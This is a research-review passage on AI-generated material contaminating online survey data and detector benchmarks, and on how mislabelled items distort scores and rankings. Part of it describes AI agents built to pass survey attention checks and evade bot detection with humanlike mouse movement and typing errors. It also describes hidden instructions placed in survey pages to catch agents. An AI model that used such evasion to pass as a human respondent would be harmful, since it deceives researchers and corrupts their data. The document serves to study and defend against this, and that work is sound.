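Of the 100 researchers with relevant experience in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 had seen signs of model use in their own data. This is a share of researchers and does not directly measure how many answers were synthetic. Some of the other 56 probably had the problem without noticing, since 60% of the researchers with more than five years' experience reported it. The survey ran from August 2025 to March 2026. Nine of the 155 researchers who completed it said they had used generative AI to answer parts of it, which the instructions had not asked them to avoid.

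The two most common signs, each mentioned by 28 of the 44, were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. Both are unreliable. People judge style poorly, as the experiments on human detection showed, and the evidence on speed is mixed. In the Prolific summarising experiment, workers who admitted using ChatGPT took 22% less time than those who did not, but Xu and Malkin's flagged participants took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but it does not support treating slow answers as human.

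The 44 researchers handled the affected data in different ways, and some used more than one:

| What they did with the suspect answers | Researchers | Share of the 44 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excluded them | 25 | 56.8% |
| Kept them with a label saying they might be generated | 12 | 27.3% |
| Set them aside for separate analysis | 11 | 25.0% |
| Kept them without special treatment | 6 | 13.6% |

Excluding suspected AI-written answers misses the ones the researcher didn't notice. It also removes authentic answers by people who happen to write like a chatbot, which may leave the remaining "human" answers less varied than those participants actually wrote. Labeling suspect answers instead keeps them in the dataset, so someone with a better test can reassess them later. The six who kept the answers untreated may have passed synthetic material on to anyone who reused their data.

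Seventeen of the 44 rejected suspicious submissions, and the same number blocked workers. Velutharambath and colleagues worry about penalising people on evidence this weak.

### Could an agent take the whole survey?

A program could also take a whole survey by itself, rather than a person using a model for some of the answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent to test this. For each survey, the agent receives a made-up identity with an age, income, education and home state. It reads each page and sends the question, the identity and all earlier answers to a language model. The model chooses a response, and the agent enters it with humanlike mouse movements, pauses and typing errors.

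The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent always typed 17. Its answers were also consistent. For instance, the older characters it played reported having children but spending no time at children's sports events.

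Westwood's experiment showed what an agent can do in a survey he ran himself. He wrote that AI fraud was probably occurring, but nobody had a precise measure of how much. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), the psychologist Justin Sulik replies that something can be possible without being common. Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey platform CloudResearch, adds that sending an agent into one's own survey is much easier than getting it into a survey on a commercial platform. Westwood accepts in the same article that people rushing through surveys for money are probably still the most common kind of fraud.

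Litman also has evidence that researchers mistake people for bots. His team investigated MTurk accounts with a history of poor answers and showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. They used the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant, in 96% of cases, and video interviews confirmed that people were behind such accounts.

A dispute about reaction times ended similarly. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested that bots might have caused odd response-time patterns in a Prolific dataset. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, compared the data with an offline experiment using a similar task and concluded that the suspicion was unfounded. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that their markers could not establish the presence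 of bots, but showed videos of agents completing three typical experiments.

### The dispute over how common agents are

Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tried to measure directly how often AI agents answer online surveys, using 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. They used six behavioural indicators and an automated check for signs that software rather than a person was operating the browser. They detected agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (April 2026) reports that the first version of the paper found agents in about 16% of 400 MTurk responses and under 1% of roughly 4,800 others.

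Even the responses flagged on MTurk were probably not from language models. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like responses from the simple scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for decades. When Gordon and colleagues had language-model agents take the survey, the agents did better than people on nearly all measures.

Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, and Gordon works there. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to collaborate, told Retraction Watch that the company has a financial stake in the result and that nobody outside can verify it without access to the tool. Prolific does have a financial stake. It promises customers twice the cost of any response in which an agent is detected, and its chief executive, Bradley, cites the study's results while promoting the company's detection tools in an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online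 research* (2026). But Gordon also co-wrote the study that found a third of Prolific workers using models to summarise, which was not good publicity for the company.

The test of the tool also leaves room for doubt. The tool caught all 125 surveys completed by five agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Zero false positives in 124 surveys is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 2%, which matters little when the tool flags almost nobody. The perfect detection score is less informative, because repeated runs of five known agents, one of them Prolific's own, cannot show whether the tool would catch an agent built to avoid it. A low detection rate could therefore mean either that few respondents used agents or that the agents evaded the tool.

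Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue against Westwood in *Reply to Westwood*, a letter that *PNAS* rejected in May 2026. Gordon co-wrote it, and Rothschild has advised Prolific. The letter distinguishes people who use a model for some answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a platform with no human involvement. The last kind is much harder to run because it needs an account with a believable history and must get past the platform's checks on identity, devices and unusual patterns across many surveys. Westwood tested none of this. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that he withholds his code, so outsiders cannot check his central result.

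Surveys shared through an open link are especially exposed to AI-generated responses because respondents need no established account on a platform. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey advertised through social media and professional groups. The researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

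### An audit with verified humans

An audit by university researchers helps settle the dispute. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to several kinds of agent, and to respondents on seven platforms. Some of the tests were useless because more than 16% of the in-person group failed them.

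The researchers kept five tests. The best one checked for unnatural typing and pasting. Another used questions that a model can answer but hardly any person can. Two hid instructions in transparent text, which software reads but people do not see. The last was reCAPTCHA, a standard program for spotting bots.

| Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of the five tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
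| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |

Prolific's 6% is not significantly higher than the rate for verified humans, but the other platforms' rates are. Those rates are also well above the 1% that Gordon and colleagues reported. The two studies may have counted different things. A person who looks up an answer or pastes in text can fail one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, whereas the check by Gordon and colleagues is designed to detect automation. The hidden instructions could also catch a person who copies a question into a chatbot, because the invisible text may be copied too. If so, much of the gap comes from people using models, a practice that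 Gordon and colleagues also found.

Most of the agents were easy to catch. Commercial agents with a simple prompt always failed at least one test. So did six agents that independent experts, who had not seen the survey, had designed to escape detection. Another agent, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, passed every test it faced, though the designer did not try to defeat reCAPTCHA. This agent took 22.5 minutes to complete the survey, compared with eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

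Running costs would have to fall by about 84% before such an agent broke even. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, don't find this very reassuring, given how fast the cost of agents has been falling. They also point out that the builders of agents can learn from every published set of tests which behaviour to suppress. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the tests, but this makes it harder for other researchers to repeat a study exactly.

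Commercial agents may also refuse to complete a survey. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three of them on their drone survey, 90 times each. Gemini's agent declined every time. Claude's completed 35 of its 90 runs, but none of the 30 that asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's completed seven of its 30 such runs. Telling the agents to avoid detection generally made Claude's and Perplexity's less likely to finish. Westwood's agent shows that people can avoid such refusals by building their own.

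For an evaluation maker, the more immediate concern is still a person who uses a chatbot to answer. When people helped one commercial agent, Atlas, through the survey, a third of the responses passed all five tests. Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may also miss people who only supplement their own answers with AI. Checking identities doesn't help, because the account belongs to a real person. Researchers who need to be sure how the answers were produced have to supervise the work or record it as it happens.

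## Benchmarks with generated or mislabelled "authentic" items

Some published benchmarks also have wrong origin labels, including at least one built to test detectors. Others have correct labels, but their items contain clues to their origin, such as a stock phrase, so a detector can score well without recognising machine writing. Evaluation makers who collect new material from journals or the web also get a mixture of human and machine writing.

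### Machine text labelled human in DetectRL

Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) built *DetectRL*, a benchmark for detectors, from 11,200 human-written scientific abstracts, news articles, stories and reviews. They used only texts released before ChatGPT to keep machine writing out. They had four language models write counterparts, then altered texts of both kinds to imitate the effects of ordinary use, for example by paraphrasing them or adding spelling mistakes. They assembled training and test sets from this corpus.

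Shill and Nandi, who used DetectRL in their experiments on altered text, found that some records labelled human in its ready-made sets contained machine text. The error affected 336 of the 1,008 records labelled human in one test set and 10,847 of 32,574 records in the corresponding training set.

They confirmed this by going back to the source corpus, where each record holds a human document, a machine document and altered versions of both. They matched the affected records to their originals and compared character trigrams, or runs of three consecutive characters ("model" contains "mod", "ode" and "del"). A text and a lightly edited copy of it share most of their trigrams, while two separately written texts on the same subject share far fewer. The source corpus had human and machine text in the correct fields, so the error arose when someone assembled the sets.

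The main text of Shill and Nandi's paper reverses the error, describing it as human text labelled as machine text. The appendix is the better source because it describes the check and gives both totals, as numbers of records labelled human.

Almost exactly a third of the records in each set are faulty, and Wu and colleagues used three methods of paraphrasing and three methods of introducing small errors. The faults may have arisen because whoever assembled the sets took one method's output from the machine field instead of the human field, though neither paper confirms this.

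A detector that judged every text in the faulty test set correctly would still be scored as making 336 false alarms. Choosing old source material could not prevent this, because the misfiled texts did not come from it. Shill and Nandi sampled from the source corpus instead, and their program repeats the trigram check on every run.

### Items that reveal their origin

In *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) identify a different defect in DetectRL. Many of its machine-generated texts contain phrases left over from generation, such as "Sure! Here is the academic article abstract:". Dingfelder and Riess call this contamination, although the texts are correctly labelled as machine-generated.

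They read part of the benchmark, wrote search patterns for the phrases they noticed, and ran these on all 56,000 machine texts. The patterns matched 20,325 texts (36%), but the rate varied greatly between models.

| Model | Stock openings | Refusals | Other leftovers | Share of the model's texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude-instant | 13,261 | 448 | 87 | 99% |
| PaLM-2 | 1,585 | 1,703 | 964 | 30% |
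| Llama-2-70b | 1,352 | 27 | 611 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 8 | 6 | 273 | 2% |

The other leftovers include words repeated from the prompt and markers for the start of the chatbot's turn. The counts are probably somewhat high, because a few patterns also match ordinary uses of words such as "abstract" and "review". The refusals are a more serious fault than the openings. With one kind of prompt, PaLM declined 396 of 700 creative-writing requests, and the benchmark includes these refusals as machine-written stories.

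To find out whether detectors rely on the leftovers, Dingfelder and Riess trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to distinguish Claude's texts from their human counterparts. It classified 99.9% of the test texts correctly. They then added a stock opening to 560 human texts, and the detector classified 68 of them (12.1%) as human. A second detector, trained on cleaned texts, classified 544 (97.1%) as human. The first detector relied so heavily on the openings that anyone could usually make it misclassify a human text by adding one.

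Cleaning made much less difference when detectors were tested on unfamiliar material. Dingfelder and Riess trained one detector on Claude's original scientific abstracts and another on the cleaned versions, then tested both detectors on other kinds of text and other models' output. The first had an AUROC of 0.878 whether or not the test texts were cleaned. The second scored 0.846 on the original texts and 0.854 on the cleaned ones. Leftovers therefore did not inflate these scores, perhaps because the other models used Claude's stock openings much less often. They may still have inflated trained detectors' near-perfect scores on familiar material, but Dingfelder and Riess did not rerun the whole benchmark to check.

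During cleaning, they deleted the refusals and removed most of the leftover phrases automatically, but gave doubtful cases to GPT-4.1-mini with instructions to remove only the leftovers. Some texts labelled as Claude's have therefore also passed through an OpenAI model. That doesn't matter if the label is only "machine", but it might affect a test of whether a detector can identify the particular model.

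Human texts can reveal their origin in the same way. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes a Russian corpus in which faulty text extraction left word-for-word repeated sentences in 97 of 837 human documents and in none of the 1,079 machine documents. A detector trained on both could learn to treat repeated sentences as a sign of human authorship. The first scan for this defect covered only the human documents, so it could not show that the machine documents were free of it. After a correction, 17 of 803 human documents still had repeated sentences.

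The Russian corpus contains no human writing from 2022 or later, because its makers saw no way to prove the origin of newer texts.

### How much new scientific writing involves a model

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* recommends that auditors begin with how a collection was assembled, because each kind of source has typical defects. For example, the scanned documents in that benchmark came from lawsuits, so many carry identification stamps and private personal data. In text published since 2023, a likely defect is undeclared AI-generated writing.

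The best-known measurements of AI use in scientific writing count words. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2024) adapts the idea from studies of excess deaths in the Covid pandemic. It extends each word's 2021–2022 trend to predict how many biomedical abstracts would contain the word in 2024, then compares the prediction with the actual number. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" appeared in an extra 4.5% of all abstracts, so models had probably helped with at least that many. Combining 222 rarer words raised this minimum to 11.1%, and a separate group of ten common words gave 11.0%.

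The published version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), estimates that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts were written with LLM assistance, and at least 40% in some groups of papers. These are minimums because a model can revise an abstract without adding any of the marker words.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tried to estimate the actual share. Let β be the share of papers that a model helped to write. Let h be the share of unaided papers that contain at least one marker word, and m the same share for model-assisted papers. The share of all papers with a marker word is then

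q = (1 − β)h + βm

Solving for β gives

β = (q − h) / (m − h) ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h)

The inequality holds because m cannot exceed 1. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with the 33% expected from the older trend. Dividing the excess of 17 percentage points by 0.67 gives a minimum of 25%. With a larger set of marker words, nearly every model-assisted paper contains at least one, so m is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore tried sets of different sizes and used the highest stable result as their estimate. In simulations with 100,000 documents a year, the estimate was always within two percentage points of the true share.

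In an analysis of about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, models had helped with an estimated 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025, and 31% of abstracts from 2024. The 2024 figure is more than twice the earlier minimum of 13.5%, partly because the simple excess used for that minimum misses many assisted abstracts, though the two collections of papers also differ.

The main uncertainty is whether people's own vocabulary has changed. An estimate of 89% means that papers without any marker word were only 11% as common as the old trend predicts. If people have picked up these words from chatbots, and unaided papers now lack them half as often as they once did, the unaided share would be 22% and the estimate would fall to 78%. Some writers now deliberately avoid the marker words, which would make the estimate too low. In a mid-2025 survey, more than 70% of the researchers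 who responded said they used models for help with writing, which is consistent with a high estimate.

These figures include papers in which a model only corrected the English, so they are not contamination rates. Model use also varies by country and by section of the paper. The estimate for full papers in 2025 was 85% for first authors in South Korea and 28% for those in the United Kingdom. In passages of equal length from December 2025, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

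Other methods give different results. Some researchers have a model write or revise abstracts, measure its word frequencies, and estimate what mixture of human and machine text would match the published literature. Two such studies of the same computer-science preprints from early 2024 arrived at 18% and 35%, and Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of prompts and models. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) compares published estimates and concludes that around 10% of all papers from 2024, or slightly more, show signs of a model's involvement. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) used a classifier that flagged 11.9% of abstracts in that field in 2024 and 18.8% in 2025, compared with under 1% before 2023. An evaluation maker who wants unaided scientific prose should therefore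 expect a substantial share of recent abstracts to be unsuitable, though the exact share is unknown.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Three recent studies used detectors to estimate how much of the web is AI-generated. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages from the Internet Archive and took the oldest saved copy of each, so its figure is for newly published pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages of any age from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies much of the web about once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and corrected for the detectors' errors, using pages from before 2022 to estimate false alarms and texts of known origin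 to estimate misses.

| Study | Pages | Period | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | First half of 2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
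| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, English only | August 2026 | 33% |

Both studies that reported 35% used detectors from the same company, Pangram, so their agreement may partly reflect shared errors. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random selection.

Two studies estimated the share of English pages of any age that contain AI text at 10% and 33%, though both used Pangram's open detector on pages from the same archive, a month apart. Differences in method could contribute to the gap. Bestvater and colleagues counted flagged pages without correcting for misses, and ran the detector on all of a page's text, often including menus and footers. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and excluded pages where it was shorter than 500 characters. An evaluation maker who sampled 1,000 random English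 pages from summer 2026 might therefore get 100 with AI text or 330, depending on which study is closer to the truth.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 6% of pages on .edu and .gov sites contain AI text, compared with 29.5% on .com sites. The rate is 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked ones, which include many small businesses and personal pages. Collecting text only from universities and governments would reduce contamination, but the resulting evaluation set would poorly represent how ordinary people write online.

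Sources of sound and images have the same problem. The music service Deezer announced in April 2026 that 44% of newly uploaded tracks were AI-generated, according to a reference in *Dream machine* (2026). Anyone who filled a "human music" category with random new uploads could get nearly half the labels wrong. Older collections are safer but may be out of date. *Deepfakes* (2025) examined iPhone photographs in LAION-5B, a very large collection of web images, and found that the collection's images were on average seven to eight years old, with few taken after 2020. These images are unlikely to be synthetic, but most lack the automatic enhancement that newer phones apply, so a detector tested on them might still mistake a current photograph for a generated one.

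### Causes, and why discovery depended on a trace

The misfiled texts in DetectRL resulted from an error in assembling the benchmark. Shill and Nandi could prove this because Wu and colleagues had published the source corpus as well as the finished sets. Without the originals, they would have had to judge the texts by their content. Matching texts to their originals also cannot reveal a label that was already wrong in the source, because the two labels agree.

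The leftover phrases and repeated sentences also came from poor checking during assembly, and simple searches found them. But such searches find less when people are more careful. Dingfelder and Riess's search would have missed 98% of ChatGPT's texts if someone had filed them as human, and it can't catch a text whose opening sentence was deleted before submission.

Journals, websites and music services already contain a mix of human and AI-generated material when an evaluation maker collects from them. Researchers can detect this in a large body of text by comparing its word counts with those of earlier text from the same source. An evaluation set of 300 new essays is too small for this comparison and has no earlier text to compare with. Even a good estimate of the share of synthetic essays would not identify which ones are synthetic.

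In deliberate submission, a crowd worker pastes in a chatbot's answer as their own. Researchers have found such cases through keystroke records, copy-and-paste activity, and admissions, none of which appear in the finished answer. Without such evidence, a dispute can be impossible to settle. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues report that there was still no conclusive finding when they wrote.

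## How wrong labels change scores and rankings

An evaluator who cannot tell which items are synthetic can still calculate how much those items might distort a score. The distortion depends on how many synthetic items there are and how the tested system responds to them, so the same items can make one system look worse than it is and another look better.

### Correct flags that count as false alarms

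Suppose that a share c of the items labelled human in a detector's test set are really synthetic. Let f be the detector's true false-positive rate and t its sensitivity to the hidden synthetic items. The detector flags a share f of the authentic items, which make up 1 − c of the total, and a share t of the hidden ones. The evaluator counts all these flags as false alarms, so

measured false-positive rate = (1 − c)f + ct

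The table compares two detectors on 1,000 items labelled human, with c = 0.05. The flags are averages.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (t) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| True false-positive rate (f) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Flags on the 950 authentic items | 9.5 | 19 |
| Flags on the 50 hidden synthetic items | 47.5 | 30 |
| Measured false-positive rate | 0.057 | 0.049 |

Detector A raises fewer false alarms and misses fewer synthetic items than B, but B's measured false-alarm rate is lower once c exceeds about 2.8%. An evaluator who chose B for that lower rate would get a detector that misses 40% of synthetic items instead of 5%.

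*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) derives the same formula for classifiers in general. It also shows that the measured miss rate stays correct, provided the classifier catches hidden positives as often as labelled ones. Under that condition, a detector's sensitivity minus its measured false-positive rate equals (1 − c)(t − f). Contamination therefore shrinks this difference by the same factor for every detector, and A still scores higher than B, at 0.893 to 0.551. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) cites a proof that the average of the two error rates is the only measure built from them that preserves rankings in this way at every level of label noise. The AUROC also preserves the ranking of detectors under the same condition, though 5% contamination would lower a true value of 0.99 to about 0.966.

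An evaluator who knows c can correct for the distortion. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) shows how to correct the usual performance measures using the hidden proportion of each class in the data. The corrected false-positive rate is f = (measured rate − ct) / (1 − c), which is very sensitive to errors in c. Detector A's measured rate of 0.057 implies a true rate of 0.02 if c is 0.04, 0.01 if c is 0.05, and zero if c is 0.06, and estimating c that precisely is difficult.

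Wrong labels distort the scores of the best detectors most. Suppose a detector flags only 0.1% of authentic items and 95% of synthetic ones. If 1% of the items labeled authentic are actually synthetic, its measured false-positive rate is about 1.05%, ten times the true rate. Researchers had this problem with email spam long before chatbots. Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, point out that labels from users or outside reviewers contain more errors than the best filters make.

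Wrong labels can also greatly change the threshold a developer chooses. In an example from *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021), 15% of the items labelled as one class belong to the other, and the threshold is set so that 5% of the items with that label score above it. The example's two score distributions imply that only about 0.6% of the correctly labelled items in that class score above the threshold. If that class were the items labelled authentic in a detector's data, the threshold would catch about 30% of synthetic items, while one that flagged 5% of the truly authentic items would catch about 64%.

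### Synthetic items that the detector misses

Hidden synthetic items may be harder to detect than labelled ones. Suppose a test set has 500 synthetic items labelled correctly, of which the detector catches 475, and 25 more mislabelled as human, all of which it misses. The detector's reported sensitivity is 475/500, or 0.95. Its true sensitivity across all 525 synthetic items is about 0.905, so it misses nearly twice the reported share. The measured false-positive rate also falls slightly, because the evaluator counts the 25 misses as correct decisions.

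When AI-generated test items are mislabeled as authentic, the ones a detector catches are counted as false positives, which makes a good detector look worse than it is, and the ones it misses are counted as correct answers. These mislabeled items raise the measured false-positive rate if the detector flags them more often than authentic items, and lower it if the detector flags them less often.

AI-generated test items could realistically go undetected. Labelled synthetic items often come from a plain request to a model, but people who pass off a model's text as their own have a reason to disguise it. Karr and colleagues tested a rewriting tool and showed how well such a disguise can work.

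Screening a test set with one detector also makes comparisons with other detectors unfair. If 25 synthetic items remain after detector X screens the set, and another detector flags 15 of them, the evaluator counts 15 false alarms against that detector and none against X.

### How far a score could be from the truth

Many evaluations compare a system's answers with answer labels instead of testing a detector. If nobody knows which labels are wrong, the evaluator can still calculate the best and worst cases. The economists Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, derived the limits for data in which at most a share λ of the observations are erroneous. They published the work in a journal as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995). If Q is the measured accuracy, the limits are

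if the labels are wrong: Q − λ to Q + λ

if the items should be excluded: (Q − λ)/(1 − λ) to Q/(1 − λ)

with any value below 0 or above 1 cut off. The first pair suits items with two possible answers, where correcting a wrong label always changes whether the system's answer counts as right. Suppose that a system gets 90 of 100 such items right and at most five labels are wrong. If it received credit for all five, its true accuracy is 85%. If it was denied credit for all five, its true accuracy is 95%.

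The second pair of limits applies when an item does not belong in the set, such as a generated question in a collection of "questions from real users". Removing five items that the system got right leaves 85 correct answers out of 95, or 89.5%, while removing five that it got wrong leaves 90 out of 95, or 94.7%. These limits do not include the ordinary uncertainty from testing on a sample of items.

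The range can't be narrowed without more information. It matters most for systems close to a perfect score. If a system scores 98% and up to 2% of the labels may be wrong, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 96% to 100%.

If the wrong labels are unrelated to the system's answers, a single estimate is possible. With two possible answers, true accuracy a and a share e of wrong labels,

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

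If label errors are random, a measured accuracy of 90% with 5% wrong labels implies a true accuracy of about 94.4%, because the errors mostly cause a good system's correct answers to be marked wrong. But a system that reproduced all the wrong labels would have a true accuracy of 85% with the same measured score. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, also derived bounds for cases in which the labeller and the classifier are not independent. This dependence is a particular danger when one language model secretly wrote the labels and another takes the test.

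*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of how researchers design benchmarks, calculates how much wrong labels could change its own results in the worst case. It compares benchmarks from 2024 with those from January to August 2026. If up to 5% of the labels in each group were wrong, the difference between the groups could shift by up to ten percentage points. Four larger increases would still be increases, including those in benchmarks for AI agents and in scoring by language models, but several smaller increases could really be decreases. According to the survey, this does not prove that its error rate is below 5%.

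### How few wrong labels can change a ranking

Suppose system A correctly answers 900 of 1,000 two-answer items and system B correctly answers 870. If 15 labels are wrong, all on items that A got right and B got wrong, A's score falls by 15 and B's rises by 15, so both score 885. Wrong labels on 1.5% of the items have erased A's lead of three percentage points, and one more such error would put B ahead.

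An item affects the gap between two systems only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. An evaluator who wants to know which system is really better can therefore check just the items on which they disagree, which may be a small part of the set. If wrong labels were unrelated to either system's answers, they would on average narrow the gap without reversing it. At an error rate of 5%, a three-point lead would shrink to 2.7 points.

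Some systems reproduce wrong labels much more often than others. Land examined reward models, which are trained to predict which of several replies people prefer. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that Land's method detected, compared with 38% for its peers. In a benchmark with 3% wrong labels, that difference would raise its score by about 1.2 points relative to theirs. The model may have been trained on the benchmark's source data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to that style of test, but its answers alone are not enough to determine which.

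### What audits found when they corrected the labels

The best-known study of test-set errors, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), predates the era of chatbots. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten widely used sets of images, text and sound. They used confident learning, a statistical method for finding suspect labels, and then asked crowd workers to check those labels. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and 6% in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Experts who checked further put the ImageNet figure closer to 20%, though more than half of the additional errors were pictures that fitted two labels.

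Correcting ImageNet's labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 image classifiers, but it greatly changed their ranking on the corrected items alone. On those items, NASNet, a large classifier, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the systematic mistakes in the labels.

They then removed correctly labelled images at random to simulate a test set with more errors. When the share of originally mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. However, they had used ResNet-50's predictions to find the suspect labels, which may have favoured similar models on the corrected items.

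*HLE-Verified* found similar results for Humanity's Last Exam. On the full set, all seven models in its main results scored higher after the corrections, but their order stayed the same apart from a broken tie. On the subset of revised questions and answers, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, moving it from third to first. The experts who corrected the exam could consult solutions from several frontier models, so the new answer key may be biased towards such models' answers.

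Correcting a small number of labels may have little effect on scores or rankings. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited 8,552 pairs of chatbot replies, each with a human judgement of which reply was better. It flagged 450 pairs, and a language model confirmed errors in 191 of them. Removing these 191 raised one system's accuracy from 68.45% to 69.19% and did not change the ranking of four differently trained versions. But randomly chosen pairs were faulty more than half as often as flagged ones, so most of the wrong labels probably remain.

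Rankings changed far more in a test of programs that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of the examples checked in one benchmark and 62.8% in another. Jin and Zhu also corrected 48 of 100 random examples from the first benchmark's development set, then ran 16 programs on the original and corrected versions of the set of 100.

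The programs moved by five places on average and by as many as nine. One called CHESS rose from seventh to joint first as its accuracy increased from 62% to 81%. In five examples, the annotators had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting, so CHESS had lost credit for correct queries. Another program's accuracy fell from 56% to 52%, partly because its queries contained the same mistake and had been marked correct.

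The correlation between the rankings before and after correction was only 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order. With 100 examples, programs of similar quality can easily swap places by chance. Jin and Zhu also reworded 19 questions, so some programs may have improved because the task became clearer. The study therefore measures the combined effect of correcting the answer key and rewording questions.

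The effect of defective questions on rankings depends on the kind of defect as well as the number of questions. *BenchMarker* (2026) tested ten language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Removing questions with leaked answers or obvious shortcuts did not change the models' ranking, but removing badly written questions moved some models by up to two places, more than removing the same number of questions at random. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports changes in public leaderboards after removing faulty tasks from five benchmarks, most of them for coding agents.

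### Test items written by a model

Synthetic items can change scores even when their labels are correct, because a model may write easier questions than people do. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading tests: DROP, which requires reasoning about quantities in a passage, and CondaQA, which requires understanding what a negated statement implies. One researcher removed invalid items, and the team kept only questions for which at least two of three human annotators agreed on the answer.

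All seven models tested did significantly better on the generated version of DROP than on the original. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 75.2 to 92.7 on a score that measures how closely its answers match the correct ones. If a fifth of the test's questions were secretly generated, o3-mini's score would rise by about 3.5 points even if every answer label were correct. Part of the difference may be due to how the generated questions were filtered, since the original questions were not filtered the same way.

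CondaQA's results were less uniform. Most models scored higher on the generated version, but Gemini-2.5-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B were significantly worse there at answering the same question correctly across four versions of a passage. In accuracy, o3-mini ranked sixth of seven on the original questions and first on the generated ones.

Gill and colleagues also showed human and generated items side by side to 16 language-processing researchers and doctoral students, who judged which better followed the instructions for building the test. These reviewers chose the generated item more often in five of six categories, though mostly by small margins. Specialists who inspect a test carefully may therefore fail to notice that it has become easier.

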